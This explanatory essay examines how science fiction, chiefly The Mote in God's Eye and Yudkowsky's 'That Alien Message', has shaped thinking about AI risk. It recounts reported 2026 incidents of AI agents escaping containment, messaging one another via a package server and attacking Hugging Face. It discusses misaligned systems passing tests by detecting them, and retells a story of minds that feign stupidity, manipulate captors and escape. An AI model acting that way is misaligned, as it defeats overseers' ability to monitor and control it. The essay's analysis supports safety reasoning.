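# How science fiction has shaped thinking about AI risk, from The Mote in God's Eye to AI 2027

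## How a story can influence thinking about AI risk

Science fiction has given people many of the names and plots they use to talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Two fictional machines are mentioned especially often. They are Skynet, the military computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, and HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Scholars and AI researchers disagree about whether such stories have helped anyone see the dangers clearly. They also disagree about the more basic question of whether the stories have changed what people think and do at all.

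People often turn to films when they think about AI risk, and two journalists with the same news in front of them can pick different films and come away with different worries. In September 2026, several employees of AI companies said in public that the technology might kill everyone, and the American radio network NPR gave its weekly film slot to killer machines. In *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow played clips from *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *2001* and *Ex Machina*. Detrow had just interviewed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over its conduct. Detrow had been thinking about *The Terminator*, and he took its moral to be that an AI with too much power will take control. Brumfiel was not sure that the world was headed for the *Terminator* outcome "just yet". He preferred *Ex Machina*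 (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust and then leaves him trapped in a building to die. He chose it because the audience never learns what the robot was thinking, and his worry was about machines that nobody understands.

Other reporters also used science fiction to frame AI news that year. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July 2026, when people were taking in the news that OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into another firm's servers. In Bulgaria, 24 Chasa's *Бунтът на машините* ("The revolt of the machines") opened a report on Anthropic's share prospectus with HAL refusing to unlock a door.

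### Five terms

The films dramatize a few ideas that researchers also discuss independently. *AI risk* is the possibility that advanced AI causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction, through misuse, accident or loss of control. According to 24 Chasa, Anthropic's prospectus names advanced AI as a potential source of catastrophic risk to humanity.

*Misalignment* means that a system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026) describes a case from Australia in which a man's AI assistant, instructed to book him an exclusive gym class, exploited a software bug and removed another customer from the waiting list. The article explains alignment as whether an AI can tell what people say from what they mean. That is too narrow, because a system can understand what its users want and still do something else. In the article's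 own account of the OpenAI break-in, the agents carried on "despite knowing they were cheating".

An *instrumental goal*, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, is one an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. An agent told to finish a month-long calculation has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down, even if it doesn't fear death and nobody mentioned survival. A *superintelligence* is a system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. A program that could plan better than the best generals and argue better than the best lawyers would meet part of this definition.

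*Containment* means limiting what a possibly dangerous agent can reach or affect. OpenAI intended many of its test agents to work alone and without open access to the internet. This containment failed, even though the agents were not superintelligent. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that the agents found they could leave messages for one another on a server for software packages, and that they also found routes to the wider internet. Around 1,200 used the message channel, and about 700 took part in activity against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

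### Machine stories before 1974

Writers had worked out the plots long before anyone had a machine to apply them to. The history in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a write-up of four expert workshops from 2017 and 2018, begins with the golden attendants that the god Hephaestus makes in the *Iliad*. It treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the pattern for later tales of creations that rise against their makers, although Shelley's creature is flesh. Four later works carried the fear over to machines:

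- 1872: Samuel Butler, in *Erewhon*, described a people who had destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve and supplant them.
- 1920: Karel Čapek, in *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", had artificial workers rebel and destroy their masters.
- 1947: Jack Williamson, in "With Folded Hands", gave robots the duty of keeping people from harm, which they perform so thoroughly that people may no longer do anything for themselves.
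- 1968: Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, in *2001*, had HAL kill astronauts after it learns that they may disconnect it.

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, so three of the four works are older than the field's name. The field existed by 1968, but no program could hold a conversation or run a ship as HAL does. Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel about aliens that readers later applied to AI, came out in 1974.

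Some people discount the fear of AI takeover because it is old. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who held that a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught the public to see takeover as the logical next step. They saw the fear as a product of culture rather than a rational assessment of the danger. The dates give this argument some support, because people feared thinking machines before they had any evidence about them. But a belief with a poor origin can still be true, and someone who had never seen a film could come to the same worry from the incident reports of 2026. The argument also assumes that fiction taught people the fear, which still needs to be shown.

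### Five routes and the evidence each needs

A story can supply vocabulary and images, frame a debate, draw people into a career, give engineers a design to copy, or prompt officials to act. These effects are worth distinguishing because people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A story's influence on vocabulary is the easiest kind to show. The word "Skynet" comes from a film, and a researcher can count how often it appears in newspapers or interviews. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, who were asked to imagine a very bad future with AI. For many, the first image was from *The Terminator*, and roughly a third used a film as shorthand; one simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so the images had spread well beyond fans. When asked separately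 what they thought would really happen, the students did not usually treat the films as forecasts, though many thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. Using a film's imagery is therefore weak evidence of believing its story, and someone who jokes about Skynet may not be worried about AI at all.

Framing means shaping a discussion by fixing which questions and comparisons it starts from. "Skynet Day" is a fair example. Kellman and Bahr compared the July break-in to films in which technology becomes self-aware and strategic, whereas Sharma described agents that were doing cybersecurity exercises and had not been told to target Hugging Face. Readers who start from Skynet will probably ask whether the machine has become self-aware, instead of how a test agent got onto the internet, which is the question Sharma's account raises. The Royal Society workshops raised a similar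 concern, that attention to implausible humanoid robots could distract from problems such as bias and privacy. Alarming frames may also do some good. When the workshops discussed nuclear power, some participants thought that public fear had helped to build a focus on safety into the industry.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described an experiment on Good Authority in which they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They tested whether attitudes changed when the questions called these weapons "killer robots". They also asked which science-fiction films people had seen, putting this question before the ones about weapons for half the sample and after them for the other half. Neither the label nor being reminded of the films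 had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

The researchers did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. This does not show that the films caused the opposition, because the researchers controlled only the order and wording of the questions, not how much science fiction people had watched. Those who had watched more may have differed from other people to begin with. The null result also does not rule out a slow effect from decades of viewing, since a reminder in a questionnaire is a small prompt.

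Any study that compares what people watch with what they believe has difficulty showing that one caused the other. Someone already uneasy about technology may seek out films about it, or age or education might explain both the viewing and the belief. There are also few people who haven't seen these films to compare with those who have. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, and even those people will have seen the Terminator in memes and stock photographs. The paper also cites a survey in which 58% of respondents got information about AI from "movies, TV, and social media", but that category is so broad that the result reveals almost nothing about fiction.

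Asking the same people before and after is better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, asking before and after the talk how likely and how important they thought AI catastrophe was. The talk presented arguments rather than fiction, and its audience had chosen to come, but the same design would work for a film. Adding a randomly assigned second group that watched something unrelated would come close to isolating the film's effect, at least in the short run.

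Evidence about whether science fiction influences careers usually comes from what people say about themselves. For *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, Stanway (2022) put up a poster at the UK National Astronomy Meeting and asked passers-by to place a sticker showing whether they loved or loathed science fiction and whether it had influenced their "career or life choices". Of 239 stickers, 93% showed an interest in the genre and 69% an influence. The poster was itself about science fiction, and the number of stickers was just over a third of the in-person attendance, so enthusiasts may well be over-represented, as Stanway acknowledges. In a smaller survey of her own department, several astronomers said that their interest in science had come first. Stanway also cites a survey of 575 people, recruited through an appeal to those interested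 in both science and *Doctor Who*, in which at least three quarters of those who answered the question saw no effect on their career or education.

People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat figures like these. In TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it*, Dave Bradley, co-author of a book on AI and myth, used the 69% to support a claim about the engineers who build AI, and described it as the share whose "career decisions" science fiction had influenced. But the respondents were astronomers, and the question also covered life choices. The evidence about AI researchers is weaker. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty researchers in the UK for *What AI researchers read* and found that literature played a part in career choice and research focus, among other things. Such interviews can show that literature influences some researchers, but twenty people are too few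 to show how common this is.

Showing that an engineer copied a design from a story takes more than a resemblance. There must be documents, or at least the engineer's own word, showing that the engineer knew the story beforehand and took a particular feature from it. Bradley reports that Pete Bonasso, of the company TRACLabs, has credited HAL as an inspiration for his work on AI systems for NASA, which is second-hand testimony. Bradley also places the "Robot Constitution" that Google DeepMind produced in 2024 in the tradition of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, but his account shows only a resemblance. A borrowed name is even weaker evidence. Stanway lists astronomical software called TARDIS, after the time machine in *Doctor Who*, but the software models supernovae. Documentary evidence takes more work to gather. For *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) built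 an archive from the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to find out how reading had influenced him. That study dealt with literature in general, but the same work could be done for science fiction.

The boldest claims concern government. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives of AI risk constrain what governments decide, and the Royal Society write-up says that misleading stories lead to bad regulation, because either officials or the public they respond to believe them. Both routes are plausible, but the Royal Society's claim comes from workshop discussions among some 150 invited experts, and nobody there tested it. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, observes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but seldom examine it with observational data. She interviewed leading figures in the campaign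 against autonomous weapons and attended its events. This can reveal how campaigners use films, but not what persuaded a minister. To show that a story influenced a decision, a historian would want a record that the official knew the story beforehand, and some sign that the decision would otherwise have been different. An official's later recollection is some evidence, but a memo from the week of the decision would be much stronger, since people may mention a film later because it makes a good anecdote.

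## The Mote in God's Eye and the problem of judging another mind

*The Mote in God's Eye* (1974), by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, is a novel about humanity's first contact with an alien intelligence. Its characters must decide how far to trust a species that is better than they are at engineering, behaves well and may be hiding something. People who worry about AI face a similar decision about machines, though readers have to make that comparison themselves because the minds in the novel are alien.

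### The plot as a series of decisions

The story takes place in 3017, when humans live on many planets under the Second Empire, a monarchy with a navy much like Britain's in Nelson's time. The Empire depends on the Alderson Drive, which lets ships jump instantly between stars, though only from certain points in space, and the Langston Field, a shield that absorbs energy. Nobody has ever met an intelligent alien.

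Roderick Blaine, captain of the warship *MacArthur*, faces the first decision when an alien craft with an enormous light-driven sail enters human space and fires a laser at his ship. He has his crew cut the capsule from the sail and bring it aboard, where they find its pilot dead. Brown (2019), in *First Contact Goes Awry*, explains that the laser was an automatic defence against meteors and that cutting the sail killed the pilot. Under fire, Blaine has no quick way to tell a safety device from an attack.

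The craft came from a star that humans call the Mote. The Empire wants to prevent further misunderstandings but also fears what the aliens might learn, so it sends two ships with opposed instructions. *MacArthur* carries scientists and will make contact. The battleship *Lenin*, under Admiral Kutuzov, will have no dealings with the aliens. Kutuzov may destroy *MacArthur* if necessary to keep the Drive and the Field out of alien hands.

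The first live alien to board *MacArthur* is an Engineer, who can improve almost any device but barely communicates. She brings two small helpers, which the humans call Watchmakers. Friendly, talkative Mediators arrive some days later. The humans learn that the "Moties" have evolved into many subspecies with different jobs. Masters give orders, Engineers build, and Mediators negotiate. The Mediators invite a party of humans to their home planet, Mote Prime, and after some debate the humans accept.

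While the party is away, the crew discovers that the escaped Watchmakers, which everyone assumed had died, have been breeding in hidden parts of the ship and rebuilding it. The crew fights them for control and loses. After the survivors leave, *Lenin* destroys *MacArthur*.

Three midshipmen, Staley, Whitbread and Potter, escape in lifeboats that the Watchmakers have altered and land on Mote Prime, where they find a fortified museum with evidence of a long and violent history. A friendly Mediator explains that all Moties except the sterile Mediators must become pregnant from time to time or die. Their numbers therefore always outgrow the planet, and each civilization ends in war. These "Cycles" have gone on for hundreds of thousands of years, and the museums exist to help survivors rebuild. The Masters have hidden all this from the humans, along with a subspecies of Warriors deadlier than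 any human soldier. The midshipmen refuse to surrender to the Warriors who hunt them down, and they die before they can report what they found.

*Lenin* goes home with three Motie ambassadors, and an imperial commission comes close to granting the Moties colonies. Then Kevin Renner, formerly *MacArthur*'s sailing master, works out the truth by looking back at the first encounter. The alien probe had ejected its other passengers into space. One of the bodies was a Warrior, and several were visibly pregnant, so nobody could pass them off as statues or religious figures.

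The Empire now prepares to send a fleet to disarm the Moties or, if that fails, annihilate them. Charlie, one of the Mediators, proposes a blockade instead. A ship that leaves the Mote by Alderson Drive can come out at only one place, inside the outer layers of a red supergiant. The Moties have invented the Drive many times, but they have no Langston Field to shield their ships, so the ships burn up on arrival and the Moties have never learned why. Human warships have the Field, so they can survive there for a while and wait for anything that comes through. The Empire adopts Charlie's plan.

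### Horvath, Kutuzov and Bury

There is a serious argument for each of the three main positions in the novel's dispute. TV Tropes, a fan-written guide to plot devices, makes the dispute sound like a clash of temperaments, describing tension between "the xenophilic scientists and the xenophobic military personnel".

Anthony Horvath, the Empire's regional Minister of Science, wants open contact, and several facts support him. When the expedition sets out, humans have caused the only death so far. The Moties are willing to trade their technology, and the humans' silent battleship in the distance gives them a good reason to hide their own weapons. One Motie faction, under a Master called King Peter, wants to tell the humans everything, but a stronger coalition overrules it. More openness from the humans might have helped King Peter's side. Contact is also the only way to find out what the Moties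 are like. Even Renner's discovery depends on it, because a body floating in space would have meant little to him if he had never met a living Motie. Horvath's position is weak, though, because he has no plan in case he is wrong about the Moties.

Kutuzov's position depends on the difference between two mistakes. If the Moties are harmless and the Empire holds back, it loses some trade and knowledge, and it can change its mind later. If they are dangerous and the Empire has given them the Langston Field, it can't take the Field back. Let *p* be the probability that the Moties are dangerous, *L* the loss if the Empire trusts dangerous Moties, and *D* the cost of holding back from harmless ones. Holding back is the better choice when

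*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If *L* is a thousand times *D*, this holds for any *p* above about one in a thousand. So Kutuzov only has to think that nobody has ruled out the possibility that the Moties are hostile.

People who want to delay powerful AI often reason in the same way, and their argument has the same weakness. Anyone can use it to justify almost anything by making *L* large enough. Kutuzov once burned a populated planet to ashes to stop a rebellion.

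Horace Bury, a merchant, first sees the Moties as a business opportunity. The evacuation of *MacArthur* terrifies him, and he returns wanting the Empire to isolate or destroy them. He argues hard against the blockade. The best case for his view is that a blockade has to work every year, while the Moties only need to get through once. With a hypothetical 1% chance of a breakout each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one would be about 22% over 25 years and about 63% over a century. The Moties are also better engineers than the people guarding them. But extermination would kill King Peter's faction along with the Masters who lied. It would also be as irreversible as handing over the Field, so Kutuzov's argument about irreversible mistakes counts against it too.

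The suspicious characters in the novel are mostly right, but this is not evidence that suspicion is the best policy, because Niven and Pournelle decided what the Moties were hiding. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Pournelle, Jerry*, he implicitly argues throughout his series of novels about the Empire that only hierarchy and military virtues can sustain civilization, most clearly in this book. Other novelists could have sent the same two ships to meet honest Moties, and Kutuzov would then have looked like a menace.

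### The Mediators and persuasion

On Mote Prime, each human visitor gets a Mediator called a *Fyunch(click)*, who studies that person and tries to learn to think like them. Someone who can predict your reactions can explain things in a way you will understand, but can also work out what would alarm you and leave it out. The Mediators do both, because they serve Masters who want friendly relations with humans but are keeping a secret from them.

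A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, learns to predict text that people have written, and in the process it becomes good at imitating how they argue. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier, 2026) cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) comparing how well AI and humans persuade people. The first, published in December 2023, covered 121 randomized trials and found AI models as good as humans at shifting people's perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. The second, published later, covered eight studies and found no significant overall difference between language models and humans.

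This falls short of what a Mediator can do. A Fyunch(click) studies one person for weeks, and an average over many trials does not show whether a system becomes more persuasive by doing that. But unlike a Mediator, a chatbot model can talk to millions of people at once, so even ordinary persuasiveness could have a large effect.

Kutuzov defends himself against the Mediators by refusing to speak to them. This gives Jock, the Mediator assigned to study him, less to work with, but she can still learn about him through the humans who do talk to Moties. An official deciding whether to shut down a persuasive AI system might sensibly avoid talking to it for the same reason, but would then depend on reports from people who had talked to it.

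Studying humans also changes some of the Mediators. Moties tell stories about Crazy Eddie, a mythical figure who thinks the Cycles can be stopped. They use his name for anyone who comes to believe in a solution, and they consider such people insane. Several Mediators "go Crazy Eddie" after exposure to human attitudes, and Whitbread's Fyunch(click) turns against her orders and helps the midshipmen. This shouldn't reassure us about AI, because a system can predict what people want without wanting it too, as a confidence trickster does. The Mediators change sides because Niven and Pournelle gave them minds that could pick up human hopes, and nobody knows whether a machine that modelled people equally well would pick them up too.

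### The Watchmakers and tools that get out of control

Watchmakers are small, four-armed creatures that help Engineers with repairs. The Engineer who came aboard *MacArthur* had dozens of them on her own ship. Before leaving it, she let out the air, killing all but the two she took with her. The crew could not ask her why, and they didn't treat her action as a warning.

Two Watchmakers could become a serious problem before anyone noticed, as a simple example that is not from the novel shows. If their population doubled every week and none of them died, there would be 2,048 after ten weeks, half of them added in the last week. A crew that first noticed something when there were 256 would have only three weeks to act before the population reached 2,048.

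The Watchmakers also alter the ship to suit themselves. By the time the fighting starts, the crew is trying to retake a vessel that no longer works the way they learned. A company that let AI agents maintain its software for long enough, without people checking the changes, could end up in a similar position. It might find that the agents were doing something it didn't want and that nobody on its staff understood the system well enough to take over.

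The closest real event so far is probably the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's test agents passed messages through a package server. In issue 471 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) named "communication and selflessness among machines" as the scariest part and said he had become much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines. Like the Watchmakers, the agents used somebody else's equipment in a way its owners had not intended. But unlike the Watchmakers, which multiply on their own, the agents had not reproduced and were running because OpenAI had set them a task. Someone trying to prevent a second incident would therefore look first at the task, the permissions and the monitoring, and a story about vermin would not help much with those.

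### The hidden Warriors and good behaviour as evidence

SFcrowsnest's review of *The Mote in God's Eye* describes the novel as "First contact as intelligence problem", using "intelligence" in the spying sense. The humans have plenty of information about the Moties, but the Moties have selected most of it.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a peaceful species would treat its visitors well with probability 0.95. A species with a hidden army also has good reason to be polite, so suppose it would treat them well with probability 0.90. An observer who starts at 50% and then sees good treatment should raise the probability that the Moties are peaceful to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or just over 51%. More months of good treatment would add little, since a species that had decided to deceive its visitors would keep treating them well. Now suppose a dead Warrior on the probe is fifty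 times as likely if the Moties have a hidden army as if they don't. Taking the body into account lowers the probability that the Moties are peaceful to about 2%.

The body is such strong evidence because the Moties did not choose it for humans to see. The same is true of the museum, which they built for their own descendants. Companies face a similar difficulty when they test how an AI system behaves before releasing it. A system that shares its makers' goals will behave well, and so will a misaligned one that has worked out that it is being tested and that passing will help it later. A pass therefore does little to distinguish the two, although it is good evidence against incompetence, which is much harder to disguise. Researchers need evidence that, like Renner's bodies, was not produced for them to see. They can look at a record of the system's intermediate reasoning, or at what it does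 when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Both are better evidence than good behavior in a test, but a record of reasoning can be incomplete, and a capable system might suspect a test where there seems to be none.

The Moties' population growth also makes them dangerous, whether or not they dislike humans. An ambassador could sincerely promise peace, and the Moties' descendants would still outgrow their new colonies. The commission could have judged every ambassador's character correctly and still made a disastrous decision. This part of the plot carries over best to AI risk. A machine that pursued electricity and land as instrumental goals, meaning as a means to some project of its own, could harm people without any hostility towards them. Films in which the machine hates its makers tend to obscure this point.

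### The blockade as containment

Charlie's plan to blockade the Mote lets the Empire avoid both trusting the Moties and killing them, and leaves room for a better answer later. Brown compares it to the Cold War stalemate of the time, when people counted each day without Armageddon as a small victory. The blockade can work only because the Mote has a single known exit and every Motie ship that uses it arrives where it can't survive.

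That advantage disappears in the sequel, *The Gripping Hand* (1993), also by Niven and Pournelle. About twenty-five years into the quarantine, a young star near the Mote is about to ignite, which will open a second route out. During the first expedition, the Moties had led *MacArthur*'s astrophysicist to believe that this was about a thousand years away, so the humans' estimate of how long the quarantine would hold came from the species they were confining.

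An AI company could make the same mistake if it asked a system to help assess its own confinement, for instance by reviewing the security code around it. This might still be worthwhile, since the system could find real flaws, but the company would need a way to check the answer without relying on the system.

In most other respects, software is harder to contain than Moties. A model is a set of files that someone can copy, and a computer network has more exits than the Mote. The package server in the July break-in was one such exit, and it was there for a legitimate purpose. The Empire can also cut the Moties off completely because it gets nothing from them. Companies build AI systems to use them, and a system that couldn't receive questions or send answers would be safe but worthless. Companies therefore have to decide which channels to leave open, and the blockade is no guide to that decision.

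### Sturgeon's objection

Soon after the book appeared, the writer Theodore Sturgeon reviewed it in *Galaxy* magazine (listed under September 1974 in Author Wars' *The Mote in God's Eye*). He called it one of the most engrossing tales he had come across in years. His one complaint was that the Moties would surely have used genetic engineering at some point to curb their population growth. This challenges the novel's premise because if the Moties could control their numbers, they would have no Cycles to conceal, and the Empire would not need a blockade.

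Some details in the book strengthen the objection. The Moties have brilliant engineers and have had hundreds of thousands of years to work on the problem. They even have a partial remedy, a hormone treatment that can turn a Master into a sterile male. These sterile Masters, called Keepers, look after resources that are too important to fight over, such as the museums.

A defender of the novel could reply that the obstacle is competition rather than ignorance. A Master who limited births among his own people would soon face rivals who had not and so had more Warriors. Family lines that resisted birth control would also outgrow those that accepted it, and after enough generations most living Moties would descend from them. Each faction may see that unlimited breeding leads to ruin and still be unable to stop alone. This explains why no single Master solves the problem, but it is less convincing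 over the full length of Motie history, in which some coalition would probably have ruled the whole planet long enough to impose a cure on everyone.

Niven and Pournelle moved partway towards Sturgeon's view in the sequel, *The Gripping Hand*. A human research institute develops a genetically altered parasite that limits Motie reproduction, and the Moties who favour peace with humans win. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the first novel as a rare application to aliens of Malthusian thinking, the idea that population tends to outgrow the resources that support it. It calls the discovery of the cure somewhat anticlimactic, but the cure matters to anyone who wants to draw a policy from the story, because it removes the premise of Bury's case for destroying the Moties in the first book, that they can never change.

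### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Moties evolved, and once the humans know about their breeding cycle, they can understand nearly everything the Moties do. An AI system might be much harder to understand, though someone who learned about AI from the Moties might expect one hidden biological fact to explain it too. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) argues that an AI can be "far less humanlike in its motivations than a green scaly space alien". The alien presumably evolved, so it probably cares about things like food, injury and offspring, whereas nothing guarantees that a machine will care about any of them. But today's language models learn from human writing, which no Motie had read before the expedition, so they may be more familiar than the Moties in some ways. People disagree about how deep that familiarity goes.

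The Moties' need to reproduce is also much more rigid than an instrumental goal. A Motie who does not become pregnant dies, whatever else she wants. An AI system has no such need unless its design or training gives it one. It may still seek resources or resist being switched off, depending on its main goal and its situation. With a different goal, or a short, limited task, it may have little reason to seek resources. Readers who attribute the Motie drive to machines would be assuming that conflict is inevitable, which people who study AI risk disagree about.

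The biggest difference is that people build AI systems. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes the task in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* as controlling both "their motivations and their options". In the first novel the Empire can affect only the Moties' options, which it does with a blockade. It cannot change what they need until the parasite arrives in the sequel. AI developers can retrain a system that behaves badly, and they can run the same test a thousand times on identical copies, whereas the Empire gets one first meeting. Their control is far from complete, since training can produce goals that nobody intended, but they have choices that Horvath, Kutuzov and Bury never had, such as whether to build a particular system at all.

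Developers are also at a disadvantage because they make the minds they have to judge. The Moties are far away, and the Empire already has a navy in place when it meets them. AI systems start out inside the companies that develop them and often work on those companies' own software. AI developers are therefore more like *MacArthur*'s crew after the Watchmakers came aboard than like the fleet guarding the exit from the Moties' system.

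### Reception and documented influence

The novel was nominated for the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards in 1975, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Niven, Larry* calls the partnership with Pournelle Niven's most successful move commercially. Publishers still quote Robert Heinlein, one of the best-known science-fiction writers of the time, who said it was possibly the finest science-fiction novel he had ever read. Heinlein was not a neutral judge, since, according to Brown, he had recommended a number of changes to the book and copy-edited the final draft.

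Other critics judged the novel on grounds unrelated to computers. Brian Aldiss and David Wingrove, who wrote a history of the genre, found the Moties fascinating but said that the style and characterization brought out both authors' weaknesses. Reason's *Science Fiction* discussed the book as a kind of throwback and traced its galactic empire to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. Brown reports that some readers found the Empire reactionary.

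Niven and Pournelle seem to have been thinking about the rise and fall of civilizations when they built the book, and their own account of it gives no support to the idea that they meant the Moties as a warning about AI. Brown notes that their essay "Building *The Mote in God's Eye*", published in the January 1976 issue of *Galaxy*, has little about the aliens because their nature was the secret at the heart of the plot. *Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle on Writing Imaginary Societies* (Kirtley, 2009) quotes passages in which the two defend the idea of a future monarchy. They reject the view of history as a "linear progression" in which things only get better. Brown says that Pournelle believed history to be cyclical, with empires repeatedly returning, and the Moties' Cycles look like an extreme version of that belief.

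The clearest mention of the novel by someone who works on AI risk is one sentence in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Humans in Funny Suits*. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The essay is about writers who give aliens human minds, a habit he thinks also spoils people's reasoning about AI. He says science-fiction readers judge authors by their ability to write "Real Aliens", recommends the novelist Jack Vance, and adds that *The Mote in God's Eye* "also gets a standard mention here". So Yudkowsky knew the book and thought of it as a stock example of convincing aliens, but he doesn't say it taught him anything about AI, and he doesn't discuss the Watchmakers, the Warriors or the blockade.

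Yudkowsky's own fiction contains a smaller trace of the novel. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a first-contact story that opens with *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, human ships travel along "Alderson starlines". When he posted it, one reader asked if anyone else saw a similarity to the Moties, and another replied that the name of the drive had probably put the book in his mind. Yudkowsky seems to have borrowed the word "Alderson" and a method of interstellar travel. He set the story in a future "where AI never worked", so it is poor evidence that the novel shaped his view of machines.

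Nick Land, a British philosopher who has written about technology and artificial intelligence, has also quoted the book. The blog Isegoria reproduces a passage he shared from the end of the third chapter, in which a character recalls learning that intelligent species stop evolving because societies protect their weaker members. Land and Yudkowsky were both interested in AI and both drew on the novel, but they used it differently, and the passage Land shared is about natural selection.

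The documents show that the novel supplied a stock example and a piece of vocabulary, but not that it led anyone into AI research, gave an engineer a design or altered a decision about AI. Niven and Pournelle later advised the American government, but on space and defence. No known survey or study shows that the book affected what the public thinks about AI. When the OpenAI agents broke out in July 2026, reporters compared them to Skynet, although the Watchmakers would have been a closer match.

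The novel may still have influenced people who never mentioned it. Many programmers read science fiction, and readers can pick up a habit of suspicion from a book without remembering where it came from. But people can also come to compare AI to aliens without the influence of Niven and Pournelle. In March 2024 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI at work, advised people to think of it as "an alien person rather than a human-built machine" (quoted in Willison 2025). He meant this as a practical tip for getting good results from a chatbot, and he warned in the same passage that current systems have no consciousness or emotions and that the comparison risks anthropomorphism, the assumption that a non-human mind has human motives and feelings.

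## Alien contact as a comparison for machine intelligence

Writers on AI risk often borrow the first-contact plot because it confronts people with a capable, nonhuman mind whose intentions are unknown. The more familiar comparisons to a bomb or a human enemy leave out part of this, since a bomb has no intentions and people can guess a human enemy's motives. Alien visitors might be friendly, hostile or interested in something unrelated to us, and a sensible person would want to know which before trusting them with anything important.

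### The signal in "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, roughly one every second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The stars are scattered around the galaxy, so something must have timed the changes for the light to reach Earth in sequence.

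Scientists read bright and dim as the two symbols of a binary code, so each change is one bit. They notice that the bits come in groups of 32. After about five hours the message starts to repeat with small differences, much as one row of a picture resembles the row above it. The flickering stops after a month and a half. The complete picture, or Grid, has 256 rows of 512 groups. Its 4,194,304 bits take up about half a megabyte, less than many phone photographs.

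After years of study, two explanations remain. The Grid might be a flat picture of a five-dimensional space, or it might encode a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. To test their theories, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. This guards against theories that fit the whole Grid only because someone kept adjusting them.

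A second Grid arrives ten years later, with some of the objects slightly moved, and fits the five-dimensional theory. The third reveals acceleration, which nobody could measure from two pictures, and the scientists must revise their equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. By then they have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a few still images.

### How much a few bits can show

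Yudkowsky interrupts the story here to claim that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

People sometimes tell him that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. He agrees, but he thinks the limit is far higher than they assume. On average, one bit can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. With *N* equally likely hypotheses, a perfect reasoner therefore needs about

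log₂ *N* bits

to find the right one. For a billion hypotheses that is only 30 bits. A less efficient reasoner who ruled out a quarter of the possibilities with each bit would need about 72. A Grid has more than four million bits, though it carries less information than this suggests because neighbouring parts resemble each other.

The calculation shows that a lack of data need not prevent such feats, but it doesn't show that any machine could perform them. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. It would need infinite computing power. A real machine has to find good hypotheses without checking them all, and counting bits doesn't measure how hard that search is. For example, a long encrypted message can contain enough information to identify its key and still be unreadable in practice.

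### The reversal, speed and containment

Thousands of years later, the scientists realize that some objects in the pictures are tentacled creatures trying to teach them the word "rock". The creatures are not very bright, and they are almost certainly running the human universe as a simulation. The humans in the story are therefore in the position of an AI run by less intelligent people.

The humans decide to get out, and they pretend to be stupid so the aliens will keep badly underestimating them. When the aliens explain how to reply, the humans study their psychology and persuade them to provide internet access. They break into alien computers, read alien physics papers and trick one alien into mixing the contents of some vials that came in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that let the humans act directly in the aliens' world. The escape takes three days for the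 aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

If an alien day is about as long as ours, the humans are thinking roughly 60 billion times as fast as their captors. Yudkowsky simply chose this speed advantage, and one reader called it completely unrealistic. A much smaller advantage could still matter. A system that worked a thousand times as fast as its supervisors would do about eight years of work in three days. But it would have only the computers its developers gave it, whereas the humans in the story have a whole planet where they can run experiments and raise new geniuses.

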